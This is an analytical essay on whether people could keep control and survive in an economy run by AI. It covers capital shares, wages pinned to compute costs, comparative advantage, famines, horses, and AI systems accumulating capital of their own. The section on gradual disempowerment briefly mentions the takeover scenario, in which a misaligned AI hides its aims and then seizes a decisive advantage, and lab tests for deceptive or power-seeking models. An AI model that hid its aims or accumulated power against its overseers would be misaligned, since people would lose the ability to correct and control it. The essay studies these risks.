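# Human control and human survival in an economy run by AI systems

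## The question and the economy it assumes

An AI-dominated economy is one in which AI systems and robots do nearly all productive work and make most business decisions. No country has one yet, but economists and AI-safety researchers already debate it because AI developers are openly trying to build machines that can do any job a person can. They also debate it because wages, elections and much else that gives people a living and a say developed in economies that could not run without people. Much of the writing is about who would get rich and how unequal people would become. Two more basic questions are whether people could still direct such an economy and whether they could survive in it.

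An exchange at the turn of 2026 contrasted the two sets of questions. On 29 December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay forecasting that full automation would make inequality among human owners grow without limit unless governments stepped in. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, replied in January with *Dos Capital*. He accepted their logic but asked why anyone should expect human owners to control such a world or survive in it.

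### Machines that need no hands

Economists write an economy's output as a production function, Y = F(K, L). Y is everything the economy produces in a year, L is labour, and K is capital, which covers everything productive besides labour, from a barber's scissors to a factory. In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit would add. The capital share is the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital. It equals the marginal product of capital times K, divided by Y. The labour share is the fraction paid for work.

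How these shares change as capital accumulates depends on the shape of F. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations, since the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra capital was of little use without extra labor, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. They also give the example of a desert whose few oases belong to a small group. An owner who digs a new oasis gets richer, but if all the owners dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls proportionally more than the quantity rises, and together they earn less than before.

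Suppose 100 workers and 100 machines produce 100 units of output, and the machines' owners receive half of it. The number of machines, K, then grows while the number of workers, L, stays fixed. If machines need workers, output Y might follow Y = 2KL/(K + L). If a machine can replace a worker, it might follow Y = (K + L)/2.

| Machines | Output, machines need workers | Owners' income | Capital share | Output, machines replace workers | Owners' income | Capital share |
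|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 900 | 180 | 18 | 10% | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| 9,900 | 198 | 2 | 1% | 5,000 | 4,950 | 99% |

If machines need workers, owners who keep adding machines drive down their own returns, and most of the gain goes to wages. Capital and labour are then called gross complements, meaning that accumulating capital lowers its share of income. They are gross substitutes if accumulation raises that share, as happens when machines replace workers. The ten-thousandth machine then adds as much output as the first, and capital's share of income approaches 1.

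The evidence that capital and labour have so far been complements is fairly good. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not substitute easily for labour, at least in the United States. They also argue that if labour were no bottleneck, factories could in effect copy themselves and each advance in technology would permanently raise the growth rate, whereas the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries. Full automation would remove the bottleneck. In a footnote added in January 2026, they define it as a state in which machines could make every good or service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work in such an economy, and what they would earn is a separate question.

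This could easily lead to extreme inequality. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Once all income comes from capital, income will be distributed as unequally as wealth, and the wealth that would matter most is even more concentrated. Trammell and Patel put the Gini for shares in public companies well above 0.9, and they estimate that the Gini for income would be about 0.95. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

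Inequality could in principle stop there. If everyone saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, all fortunes would grow at one pace and the gaps would freeze. Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, describes an argument of this type from the blog No Set Gauge, in which equally good AI advisers give every investor the same return. Trammell and Patel expect the gaps to widen instead, because the rich save more and can buy into private companies that small investors cannot reach. Small differences compound. Take two heirs who start level and both earn 10% a year, one reinvesting everything and the other spending half. After fifty years the saver is about ten times as rich, and after a century about a hundred times. In an economy that needed workers, all that saving would have pushed returns down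 and wages up. (A Gini coefficient cannot pass 1, so what grows without limit is the ratio between fortunes.)

Trammell has since become less definite about one step in this argument. In June 2026, speaking with Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, on Patel's podcast (*Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*), he called the effect of full automation on the overall capital share "ambiguous". The reason is that people might insist on humans for a few services, such as ballet, while machines make everything else. If people tire of machine-made goods faster than the supply of those goods grows, spending shifts to the ballerinas and the labour share rises. This is the same effect as in the oasis example, with everything machines make in place of the water.

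His central prediction is still that the capital share will rise. He suggested that a Mongolian economist of the distant past might have expected people to get their fill of horses, yurts and yogurt and spend the rest on singers, yet people invented new things to buy and the singers' share stayed negligible. The analogy is reasonable but doesn't settle the point, and Imas complained that economists lack the data on consumer demand that would. A capital share of exactly 1 is best treated as a limiting case, and the question of control does not depend on reaching it. People whose work brings in a twentieth of national income would already have lost most of the bargaining power that work now gives them.

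### The premises Mowshowitz added

Mowshowitz began by listing the assumptions the forecast needs to be true. Trammell and Patel had stated some of them: AI replaces all labour, returns on capital are high and favour large investors, the world is stable enough for fortunes to pass down intact, and nobody redistributes much. He labelled the rest implicit.

- The world goes on supporting human life.
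- People remain the main holders of capital.
- People control their own decisions and invest sensibly, although machines overmatch their minds.
- Everyone respects private property indefinitely, on any scale, up to and including galaxies.

The essay's remedies also assume a working human government that can tax capital and collect the taxes. Mowshowitz said that the conclusion follows from all these premises as "basic math", but he objected that it depends on implicit premises the essay doesn't defend. He argued most forcefully about ownership. The best returns, he said, will go to whichever AI systems someone has instructed, directly or indirectly, to seek them, so if the law lets AI systems own property, they will end up with the capital. Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts to become larger owners, and he found it odd that they hadn't considered that AIs might too.

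This criticism is partly fair to the essay. Trammell and Patel wrote that they wanted only to explore what follows from Piketty's model in a world of capital-driven growth, and doubting that such a world will come does not refute a claim about what would happen if it did. They also defended one of the premises at some length, arguing that democracy could outlast the usefulness of labour because power can rest on the ability to destroy as well as the ability to produce. But they also called it hard to deny that such a world is coming. They advised readers who want a share of it to start accumulating wealth early and invest in private AI companies, which is worth doing only if the unstated premises hold.

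According to Mowshowitz, Patel later added that readers had misunderstood him and that the inequality is itself the problem. He said it would be hard to justify Larry Page's heirs owning galaxies even if everyone else had ten million dollars a year. Mowshowitz would gladly take the ten million if the political order were stable enough for him to enjoy it. Their disagreement here is about fairness, and it matters only if the premises have already come true.

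### Owning, deciding and staying alive

The premises bear on three different things: who owns the capital, who decides what it does, and who survives. These are easy to confuse because they currently overlap a good deal. A shareholder, for example, can sell the shares, vote at the annual meeting and buy food with the dividend. But ownership, control and survival need not go together, and some examples of this are already familiar.

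A person can have formal ownership of a resource, meaning they own it in law, without effective control, meaning the ability to decide what is done with it and have that decision carried out. Trammell and Patel note that family trusts already leave wealth to descendants while denying them the right to spend it quickly, so heirs benefit from a fortune they cannot direct. A commenter under *On Owning Galaxies*, a January 2026 post attacking the idea that property rights would survive, quoted a larger example from the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. In one of its endings, investors become trillionaires, but even the richest tycoons rank below the tiny group of people who control the AI systems.

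It is just as common for people to have a say over wealth they don't own. As of 2022, 42% of Americans held no stocks, but the citizens among them can still vote for a government that taxes stockholders.

People can also survive without owning or deciding anything. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues compare this to the position of cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Ownership does not guarantee survival. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel think almost no asset is less suited to gaining from automation than a cheap house. Someone with secure title to a house in Kansas City and no income would have shelter but no money for food.

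Political decisions can be separate from decisions about production. In a footnote, Trammell and Patel describe an economy in which the state owns all the capital and competing AI entrepreneurs run it. Private individuals would receive cash, choose what to consume and take part in politics, but would make no decisions about production. Whether people "control" that economy depends on whether their political decisions still bind the machines that carry out production.

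### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, an AI-safety researcher at Charles University in Prague, was among the first to object to the inequality forecast. In a comment under the essay, he praised the economics but said he had close to zero trust in the conclusions as a description of the future, because he expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly nothing. The *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, published eleven months earlier, contains the reasoning for that view and most of the vocabulary that later writers use.

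Its central idea concerns why economies and states serve people. Some of the reasons are explicit, such as people's ability to vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. Others are implicit, because economies and states also need people's work and cooperation. The tendency to serve people for this reason is called implicit alignment. For example, a city dweller can reliably get a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, schooled and willing. The online essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that replacing labour with AI gives a society less reason to care about its people.

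Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on six claims. Large social systems such as economies and governments now serve human preferences fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. They do so partly because people deliberately act to shape them and partly because they rely on human labour and thought. As that reliance shrinks, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when a company uses its economic power to gain political influence. If enough of this happens at once, people lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and eventually, perhaps, the ability to keep themselves alive.

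How bad the outcome is depends on how far the process runs. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. Growth is fast, incomes may rise through dividends or public payments, and most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to human wants. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs, however rich the economy is. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or supply chains for human goods might decline because human customers are too small a part of the market. Mowshowitz's ten million dollars a year belongs to the relative case, but he worries that nothing would keep the world there.

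Gradual disempowerment differs from the sudden takeover that dominates older writing on AI risk, in which a misaligned AI system (one pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend) seizes a decisive advantage, perhaps after hiding its aims for a time. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any plot, even if every company's AI does exactly what the company wants, which specialists call single-single alignment, because firms that keep people in the loop lose business to firms that do not. Laboratory tests for deceptive or power-seeking models are designed to detect the risk of takeover, and a model could pass all of them and still contribute to gradual disempowerment. The two can also combine, since people who have already handed over most decisions would find it hard to resist a takeover.

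The gradual account is weakest on evidence. Kulveit and colleagues concede that implicit alignment is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen its absence. No modern society has run without needing its people, so the argument has to rely on theory and on cases where that need was weaker or stronger.

Today's economy is also still far from the one the question assumes. In the June 2026 conversation with Patel, Imas said that the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs was higher than at any time except the peak of 2000. He had read a recent report from the Budget Lab at Yale and could see barely any effect of AI on employment, apart from possibly slower growth in hiring of junior software developers. Trammell said that capital receives about 50% of the income from American computers and electronics, counting labour across the whole supply chain, including the work that went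 into the machines that make them, and that this share has been very stable.

High employment in 2026 is less reassuring than it looks, because it fits a future in which wages later collapse as well as it fits one in which people always find work. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simplified path, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, on which wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. The supply-chain share is the better gauge, since it can reach 100% only when no step in making a product needs a person. Trammell expects some goods to reach 100%, and he thinks the economy becomes different in kind at that point.

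## Whether people could live by their work

Most people who are not rich depend on wages to live. In a competitive market, a worker earns her marginal product, and if a machine can do the same job, the employer will pay her no more than the machine would cost. Whether she can live on that wage depends on how the cost of having a machine do a day of her work compares with the cost of a day's subsistence, meaning the food, water, shelter, energy and care that keep her alive.

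The labour share is a poor guide to whether people could live by their work. In the earlier example of 100 workers whom machines can replace, increasing the number of machines from 100 to 9,900 cuts labour's share from 50% to 1%. The workers lose nearly all their importance to the economy, but each still earns half a unit of output.

### Wages set by the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models where wages would settle. (He has sat on an advisory council of the AI developer Anthropic since May 2025.) He assumes that developers eventually learn to do every kind of useful work with computers, and that compute, the total amount of calculation the world's computers can perform, grows without limit. For physical jobs, compute also includes the energy that machines use.

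For each kind of work, some amount of compute, which he writes as α, can then reproduce a day of a person's work. The total amount of that work done in the economy is X = L + Q/α, where L is the number of days people spend on it and Q is the compute used for it. If reproducing a bookkeeper's day takes 10 units of compute, 1,000 units do 100 days of bookkeeping.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy needs ever more of it to keep growing. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science and national security. He calls work supplementary if people value it but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Crafts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary, and he suspects academic economics is too.

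Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work. The number of people is limited, so any bottleneck that only people could clear would hold back everything else, and its price would climb until compute was the cheaper way to do it. From then on, a worker adds to output in the same way as extra computers do. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where A is the output that one more unit of compute yields, Q is now total compute, and H is all human work, measured by the compute it would take to reproduce it. Before automation, compute and people made each other more productive. Now they simply add up, and output rises in a straight line with compute.

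If a unit of compute yields $20 of output and a bookkeeper's daily work takes 10 units to reproduce, employing her saves $200 of compute a day, so her wage is $200 a day. It stays at $200 however large the economy grows. Hotel receptionists and others in supplementary work may keep their jobs, but they earn less than the cost of the compute that would replace them, since otherwise their employers would replace them.

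Labour's share of income is then at most H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero as compute grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The long-run ceiling on computing could be as high as 10⁵⁴ operations a second. At that ceiling, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

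### How low pay could fall

Restrepo is more optimistic about the level of pay. In his model, total wages never fall below what they were before AI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and worked exactly as people used to, they would produce as much as before, and a competitive economy would not keep them in jobs where they added less than that.

This guarantee covers only the total, so individuals can still lose a great deal, especially if the timing of each job's automation depends on progress in software rather than on the supply of computers. A surgeon who performs the last tasks in her field that no machine can do is paid extra because her skills are scarce. Once a machine can do those tasks, her pay immediately drops to the cost of the compute it uses.

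The guarantee also depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if these are scarce, though he expects AI to expand the supply of both. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That may be true of humanity as a whole, but people who own no land would not receive the rents.

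Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, bases a gloomier forecast on this gap. He adds land, W, to a standard production function, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, in which A now stands for technology and the exponents sum to 1. He treats AI systems as extra labour. With illustrative exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, wages would fall by about 94% if AI multiplied the workforce by 1,000 and nothing else changed. If factories, roads and other capital also grew a thousandfold, wages would only halve, and doubling A would restore them.

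How fast wages fall depends on what stays scarce. They crash if AI workers multiply much faster than the equipment they need, and fall slowly if land is the only limit. Barnett thinks better technology could hold wages up for many years, but not forever. Even 1% annual growth would increase productivity by a factor of about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

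Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell below subsistence, workers died of hunger, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AI workers would remove this floor under wages, because they can keep working for a wage that covers only their energy. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

These odds are his personal estimates, not outputs of the model, and they cover only wages. He stresses that dividends, public payments or charity could still keep people comfortable. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, are more confident that most people would end up much better off, but they wrote it for their own company, Mechanize, whose business is automating work.

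### Trading and still going hungry

A common reply is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo made famous. A person has a comparative advantage in a job if she gives up less other work to do it than a machine would, even if the machine is better at every job.

Suppose a machine can translate 100 pages or clean 10 rooms in a day, and a person can translate one page or clean one room. Each room cleaned means ten fewer pages translated if the machine does it, but only one fewer if the person does. She should therefore clean rooms and buy translations. If a page sells for 10 cents, a machine's day is worth $10 and a room is worth $1. A day of cleaning then buys her ten pages, while she could translate only one herself.

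That is a tenfold gain from trade, but she may still starve. If a day's food costs $5, her $1 buys a fifth of it. She can't bargain for more, because she competes with machines that clean rooms at that price. In Restrepo's model this could not happen to workers as a whole, since they could stop trading and feed themselves by their own labour. It can happen if growing food takes land and the worker has none.

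Defenders of the principle mostly accept this. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind built a tool that demonstrates comparative advantage between people and AI. The reply *On comparative advantage and AGI* discussed how people without capital would survive, a question the tool leaves open. Maxwell Tabarrok, a blogger, had argued that AI would not make labour worthless. In the comments under *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one reader believed that Tabarrok had conceded that guaranteed work need not pay enough to eat, and that the real disagreement was over whether AI will become so cheap to run that hiring a person is never worthwhile.

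Optimists argue that people will still have paid work because compute will always have better uses than replacing them. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of a radiologist, who should keep the cases that need judgement because the compute needed for those cases could read thousands of routine scans instead. But this argument depends on compute staying scarce, and the article accepts that the floor under wages drops as compute gets cheaper.

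Copying makes the problem worse. The person in the example earns $1 because a machine that cleaned the room would give up a tenth of a day of translation, and a full day is worth $10. If the owner can start another copy and run it for 50 cents a day, no machine has to stop translating, and cleaning the room costs 5 cents. A commenter under *What about the horses?* estimated that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. Copies still need chips and power, so some opportunity cost remains, but it is the cost of one more copy rather than the value of the best work an AI can do.

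Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery would not hurt workers, but by 1821 he had changed his mind (Krugman, 2026, *Technology, Capital and Skills*).

### Famines and horses

In the past, some people could no longer buy food with what they earned from their work. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people can starve while food is available. He used "entitlement" to mean the goods a person can lawfully obtain by using or exchanging what she owns. A landless labourer owns little besides her ability to work, so her entitlement to food collapses if wages fall or food prices rise faster than wages.

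Sen's best-known case was the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between two and three million people. He estimated that the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime demand had pushed the price of rice far beyond what rural labourers could pay. Some later historians, including Cormac Ó Gráda, think the shortage of rice was more serious than Sen allowed. Their view weakens Bengal as an example of famine without a severe food shortage, but landless labourers and fishermen still suffered far more than people who had rice to sell.

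The comparison with Bengal is imperfect. An AI-dominated economy could be worse for people because the machines that undercut human labour would stay, whereas the price of rice eventually came down. It could also be better because Bengal was poor and at war, while an AI-dominated economy could feed everyone with a tiny part of its output if its owners or governments chose to.

Working horses are a closer example of a permanent loss of usefulness. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that they stayed central to the English and then the American economy through the 600 years before 1900, despite immense technological change. The number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to *You are not a horse*, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left on farms. An article published by the World Economic Forum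 (2015) explained the decline in terms of wages: the marginal horse was no longer worth its feed and care. *Reshaping the Landscape*, a history of the tractor, estimates that farm animals ate the output of about 22% of harvested American cropland between 1880 and 1920.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, objects that people, unlike horses, can use technology and capital; a farmhand can learn to drive the tractor. This explains why earlier machines raised human wages, but it protects people less if AI can also drive the tractor and learn any new job as quickly as a person can. Other differences matter more for survival. People can own land and shares, vote, and decide for themselves whether to have children. Horses could do none of these things, and their numbers fell because their owners bred fewer of them and sent others to slaughter.

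The history of horses does show that centuries of steady demand for labour don't guarantee future demand. A toy model in the discussion of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* suggests watching how fast two kinds of technology improve. If technology that makes people more productive improves fast enough, they can stay employed at wages above subsistence indefinitely. If it improves by 1–2% a year while full automation improves by more than 10%, human labour eventually becomes obsolete.

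### Whether labour's share would really reach zero

Some economists doubt an earlier step in the forecast. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Brian Albrecht calls a labour share of zero a knife-edge, an outcome that needs conditions to hold exactly, and says Krier reaches basically the same conclusion. Albrecht thinks this could happen only if machines become perfect substitutes for people in everything or capital keeps growing faster than labour forever.

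Capital can grow forever only if investors always earn enough to keep adding machines. They need perhaps 3% a year as compensation for waiting, plus enough to cover the value the machines lose. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's model is better, and Albrecht thinks a loss of 30% a year is plausible. Each new machine would then have to return more than 33% a year, no matter how many already exist. If returns ever fall below that, capital stops accumulating, and its share of income might settle at 70% or 80%.

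In Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), the economist Garett Jones mocks the certainty on this subject by arguing for the opposite extreme. He suggests that capital might become so abundant that, like air, it has no price, and its share of income would be zero. The blog presents this as a thought experiment, not a prediction.

Albrecht's argument is less reassuring for workers than it seems. He assumes a fixed number of workers, which rules out starvation, although he adds that workers don't starve in his model anyway. A labour share of 20% could go mostly to a few highly paid people. If machines lose 30% of their value each year because better ones keep arriving, the cost of having a machine do a day of human work is probably falling too.

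### Paying for a person

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. He thinks an AI therapist that never tires and knows the patient perfectly would win over most people who now insist on a human. If he is wrong, some work will have no machine substitute at any price.

Ben Thompson thinks people could still live by their work. In *AI and the Human Condition*, an essay in his technology newsletter Stratechery, he argues that people want other people, whether as podcasters, artists or lovers, and that human art may become more valuable once machine art is everywhere. He also points out that new jobs have replaced old ones before. Farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and employs about 1% now, and the people who left the farms found better-paid work that nobody had imagined.

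The farming example is the weaker of his two arguments. Displaced farm workers moved to factories and offices because machines could not do the work there, but under full automation machines could do that work too. The preference for people is a better argument, because a robot can copy everything about a singer except being human.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell gives a worked example of his point that spending shifts to the ballerinas once people have had their fill of machine-made goods. He imagines a consumer whose satisfaction is 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ), where K is machine-made goods and L is human work. She could live almost as well without any human work. Yet if K grows without limit while L stays fixed, she ends up spending nearly everything on L.

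Trammell doubts that things would go this way, for the same reason that Mongolia's singers never came to dominate spending. New goods compete with old favourites even when they don't resemble them. Coca-Cola Original had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, although the company controls its supply and no rival sells the same drink. People also have limited time. They might decline to see a human performer even for free, because they could spend the evening on far more absorbing machine-made entertainment. Trammell admits that chess is a counterexample, since people pay more to watch humans play than to watch stronger programs. But the market for this kind of work is small. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of American GDP.

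Even if the taste for human work lasts, it helps workers only if buyers can afford their work. In Trammell's numerical example, with five units of machine-made goods and one of human work per person, anyone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys no human work, while the very richest spend about five-sixths of their money on it. Similarly, Sen found that people in Bengal put off haircuts as they spent what they had on rice, and in some districts a haircut lost most of its value measured in food.

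People also can't solve this problem by hiring one another. Suppose a town of 1,000 people without land or shares buys all its food from automated farms, at $5 per person per day. The residents can pay each other for songs and haircuts, but this brings no new money into the town. The $5,000 they need for food each day has to come from outside, through selling work to people who own machines or land, public payments, or charity.

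If ownership were widespread, most people would have money to spend on human work and would not need wages to survive. If only a few rich people were owners, everyone else's living would depend on what those few wanted to buy. They might want large human staffs and live concerts, though stars could take most of the pay. Trammell expects the richest people to compete more and more over the size of their fortunes, which they can do without hiring anyone.

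## Whether people would keep the capital

People who own enough machines, land or shares could live on the returns instead of wages, much as pensioners live on savings. But even if people owned everything at first and courts kept enforcing every title and contract, people could lose ownership of most of the economy without anyone breaking a law. This would happen if AI systems came to hold some capital for their own purposes, with no person entitled to the returns, and that capital grew faster than the rest.

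### The arithmetic of a growth gap

Let M be the capital that machines hold and H the capital that people hold. If M grows at a rate a each year and H at a rate h, then after t years

M/H = (M₀/H₀) × ((1 + a)/(1 + h))ᵗ

where M₀ and H₀ are the starting amounts. Start the clock when machines have acquired 1% of all capital, a ratio of 1 to 99. To draw level with people, they need the ratio to rise 99-fold. If their capital grows at 15% a year and people's at 10%, the ratio rises by about 4.5% a year and parity takes about 103 years. At 60% against 30%, it takes about 22.

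| Growth of machine-held and human-held capital | Years to parity from a 1% machine share | Human capital by then | Years to parity from a one-millionth share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 10% | 103 | 19,000 times larger | 311 |
| 60% and 30% | 22 | 330 times larger | 67 |
| 15% and 15% | never | – | never |

The size of the initial holding matters less than one might expect. If the world's wealth is about $500 trillion, a millionth of it is $500 million. At a constant growth rate, starting with that instead of $5 trillion only triples the time needed to reach $500 trillion.

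People who own anything become very rich on these paths, so their disempowerment is at first only relative. But the human share of capital keeps falling after it reaches 50%. If human-owned capital grows 10% a year and the rest grows 15%, the human share would fall from 50% to 1% in another 103 years.

### What could open the gap

The simplest reason people's capital would grow more slowly is that people spend money on themselves. Suppose all capital earns 15% a year, but people spend 5% of their wealth each year while AI systems reinvest everything. People's capital then grows at 10%, as in the first row of the table. AI systems need chips, power and repairs, but these are production costs that human owners of machines also pay.

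Taxes can widen the gap if they fall on people and not on machines. Mowshowitz raises this objection to the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion of paying for redistribution by taxing things like health care and well-located homes, which people buy and AI systems don't. The effect also depends on what happens to the revenue. If a government taxes rich people and puts the money in a public investment fund, the capital is still in human hands. A tax on machine-held capital would stop the gap from widening if, for example, it took a third of a 15% return. That would cut the return to 10% and keep the human and machine shares of capital constant.

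People may also invest worse than machines. In the argument Alexander describes, this problem disappears because everyone has an equally good AI adviser. But a client has to be able to tell whether her adviser is any good. If it earns her 10% when she could have had 15%, she can find out only by comparing her results with other people's, and that won't help if all the advisers underperform in the same way.

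### Millidge and the landowners

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people would probably fall behind even if change were peaceful and gradual and humans owned all the capital at the start. He compares them to the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held almost all the capital in most societies and ran their politics. Landowners seemed ideally placed to own the new economy, because factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, but within 100 to 200 years they were at best minor players in it.

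Millidge thinks this happened partly because capital changed form. A farm's yield was predictable and hard to increase, while a factory was riskier but could expand and earn far more. Industrialists who began with a small loan could therefore overtake families who had owned land for centuries. AI may also create new kinds of capital, and the people who own most of today's capital might not own the new kinds.

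Landowners also failed to capture all the value that others created on their land. A landlord could charge a tenant farmer nearly everything the land produced beyond what the farmer needed to live on, because both knew what it would produce and the farmer had few alternatives. He could not do this to an industrialist, who knew much better what a factory on the site would earn and could rent from another landlord instead. Similarly, Millidge expects AI systems to keep some of what they produce, because human investors won't know how much they could demand.

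Owners of capital can lose much of their share of total wealth even if they miss only a little of each wave of growth. Suppose each wave creates far more wealth than existed before it, and existing owners capture 99% of the new wealth. After 69 waves, the original owners hold half of the total. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than 50%, and at 50% the original owners would hold less than 1% after seven waves. Faster growth brings the waves closer together, so the original owners' share would shrink sooner.

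He thinks people would probably live much better than they do now, even as their share shrinks over decades or centuries. He also expects their political power to outlast their economic power.

The weak point in this argument is the 50% figure, which describes turnover among human fortunes. When a new founder overtakes an old family firm, the family's share falls but humanity's share is still 100%. The calculation applies to humanity only if the newcomers are AI systems that own what they earn.

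### What happened to the aristocrats

Readers of Millidge's essay disagreed about whether past elites kept their wealth. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that people notice the dynasties that survived, and asked about the French royals and the Qing.

Probate records, which list what people left at death, are better evidence than anecdotes. An article in The Conversation analysed those of British peers from 1858 to 2018. The peers' mean wealth peaked at over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century and later fell to about £5 million, though the typical peer still died a millionaire. Their recorded wealth did not collapse with farmland prices in the last quarter of the nineteenth century, which suggests that many had already moved money into other assets. It began to fall after the First World War, around the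 time the top rate of inheritance tax doubled to 40%, and it fell roughly in step with the wealth of other rich Britons.

These records leave out family trusts, and the researchers excluded land tied up in legal settlements, so the records could miss part of the landed families' losses. They also include newly rich men with recent titles. Swedish nobles seem to have done worse. *Aristocratic Wealth and Inequality in a Changing Society* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2019) uses more than 200 nobles' probate inventories for each of four years between 1750 and 1900, and finds fortunes that were modest beside the British ones.

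The British record therefore gives Millidge's mechanism only limited support. Peers could buy into the new economy, and many apparently did. Much of what they later lost seems to have gone to taxes imposed by a state they no longer ran. This is also a warning for human owners, but about losing political power more than about low returns on investment.

### Buying the whole economy

The peers' example suggests that a simple defence is to own a little of everything. An index fund does this by buying shares in every company on a list, so people who held one would not need to guess which new kind of capital would become most valuable.

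Millidge replies that nobody can invest in the whole economy during an upheaval. The S&P 500 covers large, established companies, but most of the growth at such times comes from new ones. Venture capital funds can buy into many startups, but even in Silicon Valley no fund owns a piece of every one. Some of the fastest-growing businesses also need so little outside money that their founders never have to sell a stake.

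*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models the problem for an ordinary household. The singularity here is a sudden leap in AI that shifts consumption towards the owners of private AI companies. Households cannot buy into those companies, so they buy listed AI shares as partial insurance, which raises their price. With a 1% probability of a singularity, AI shares cost roughly twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares. Letting more people trade stakes in private companies would help, but households still couldn't buy stakes in companies that don't exist yet.

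This is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary saver can protect her share, but a much weaker reason to think humanity would lose its share, because the winners in the model are people. A saver who misses the boom loses out to a founder. Humanity's share would fall only if some of the wealth outside the index belonged to no human.

### Money that can buy talent

Rudolf Laine, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, expects newcomers to lose. In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, he starts by observing that money is surprisingly bad at buying exceptional work. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt at powered flight. Rich people struggle to recognise talent, can't copy it, and often can't persuade talented people to drop their own ambitions.

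AI that replaces labour would remove most of these obstacles. Anyone who can afford the computers could run copies of the best AI scientist, and the copies would work on whatever the buyer wanted. A venture capital fund could launch hundreds of AI-run startups without having to find human founders. Laine concludes that people who own a lot of capital when AI replaces labour would have a permanent advantage. Everyone else would lose the usual way of rising from nothing, which is to do outstanding work.

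He finds this future bleak. He thinks it would at best resemble a richer, more unequal and completely static Norway, with AI in place of oil. His main concern is that states and other powerful institutions would no longer need people. But his argument also helps to answer Millidge, who observes in a footnote that industrialists got good terms from landowners because there were few industrialists and many landowners. Copying would reverse this. If any owner of computers can start another copy of the best AI entrepreneur, no copy can hold out for a share of the profits unless all of them hold out together.

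*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) separates AI software from the physical capital it runs on, such as chips and robots, and reaches a related result. Once software can do every essential task, it can spread to all the suitable hardware, and hardware becomes the scarce input. The share of income paid for AI services may rise sharply for a while, but it eventually falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital. An AI system could therefore hold a lasting share of the economy only if it kept some of its earnings and bought hardware with them.

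### Whether an AI could keep what it earns

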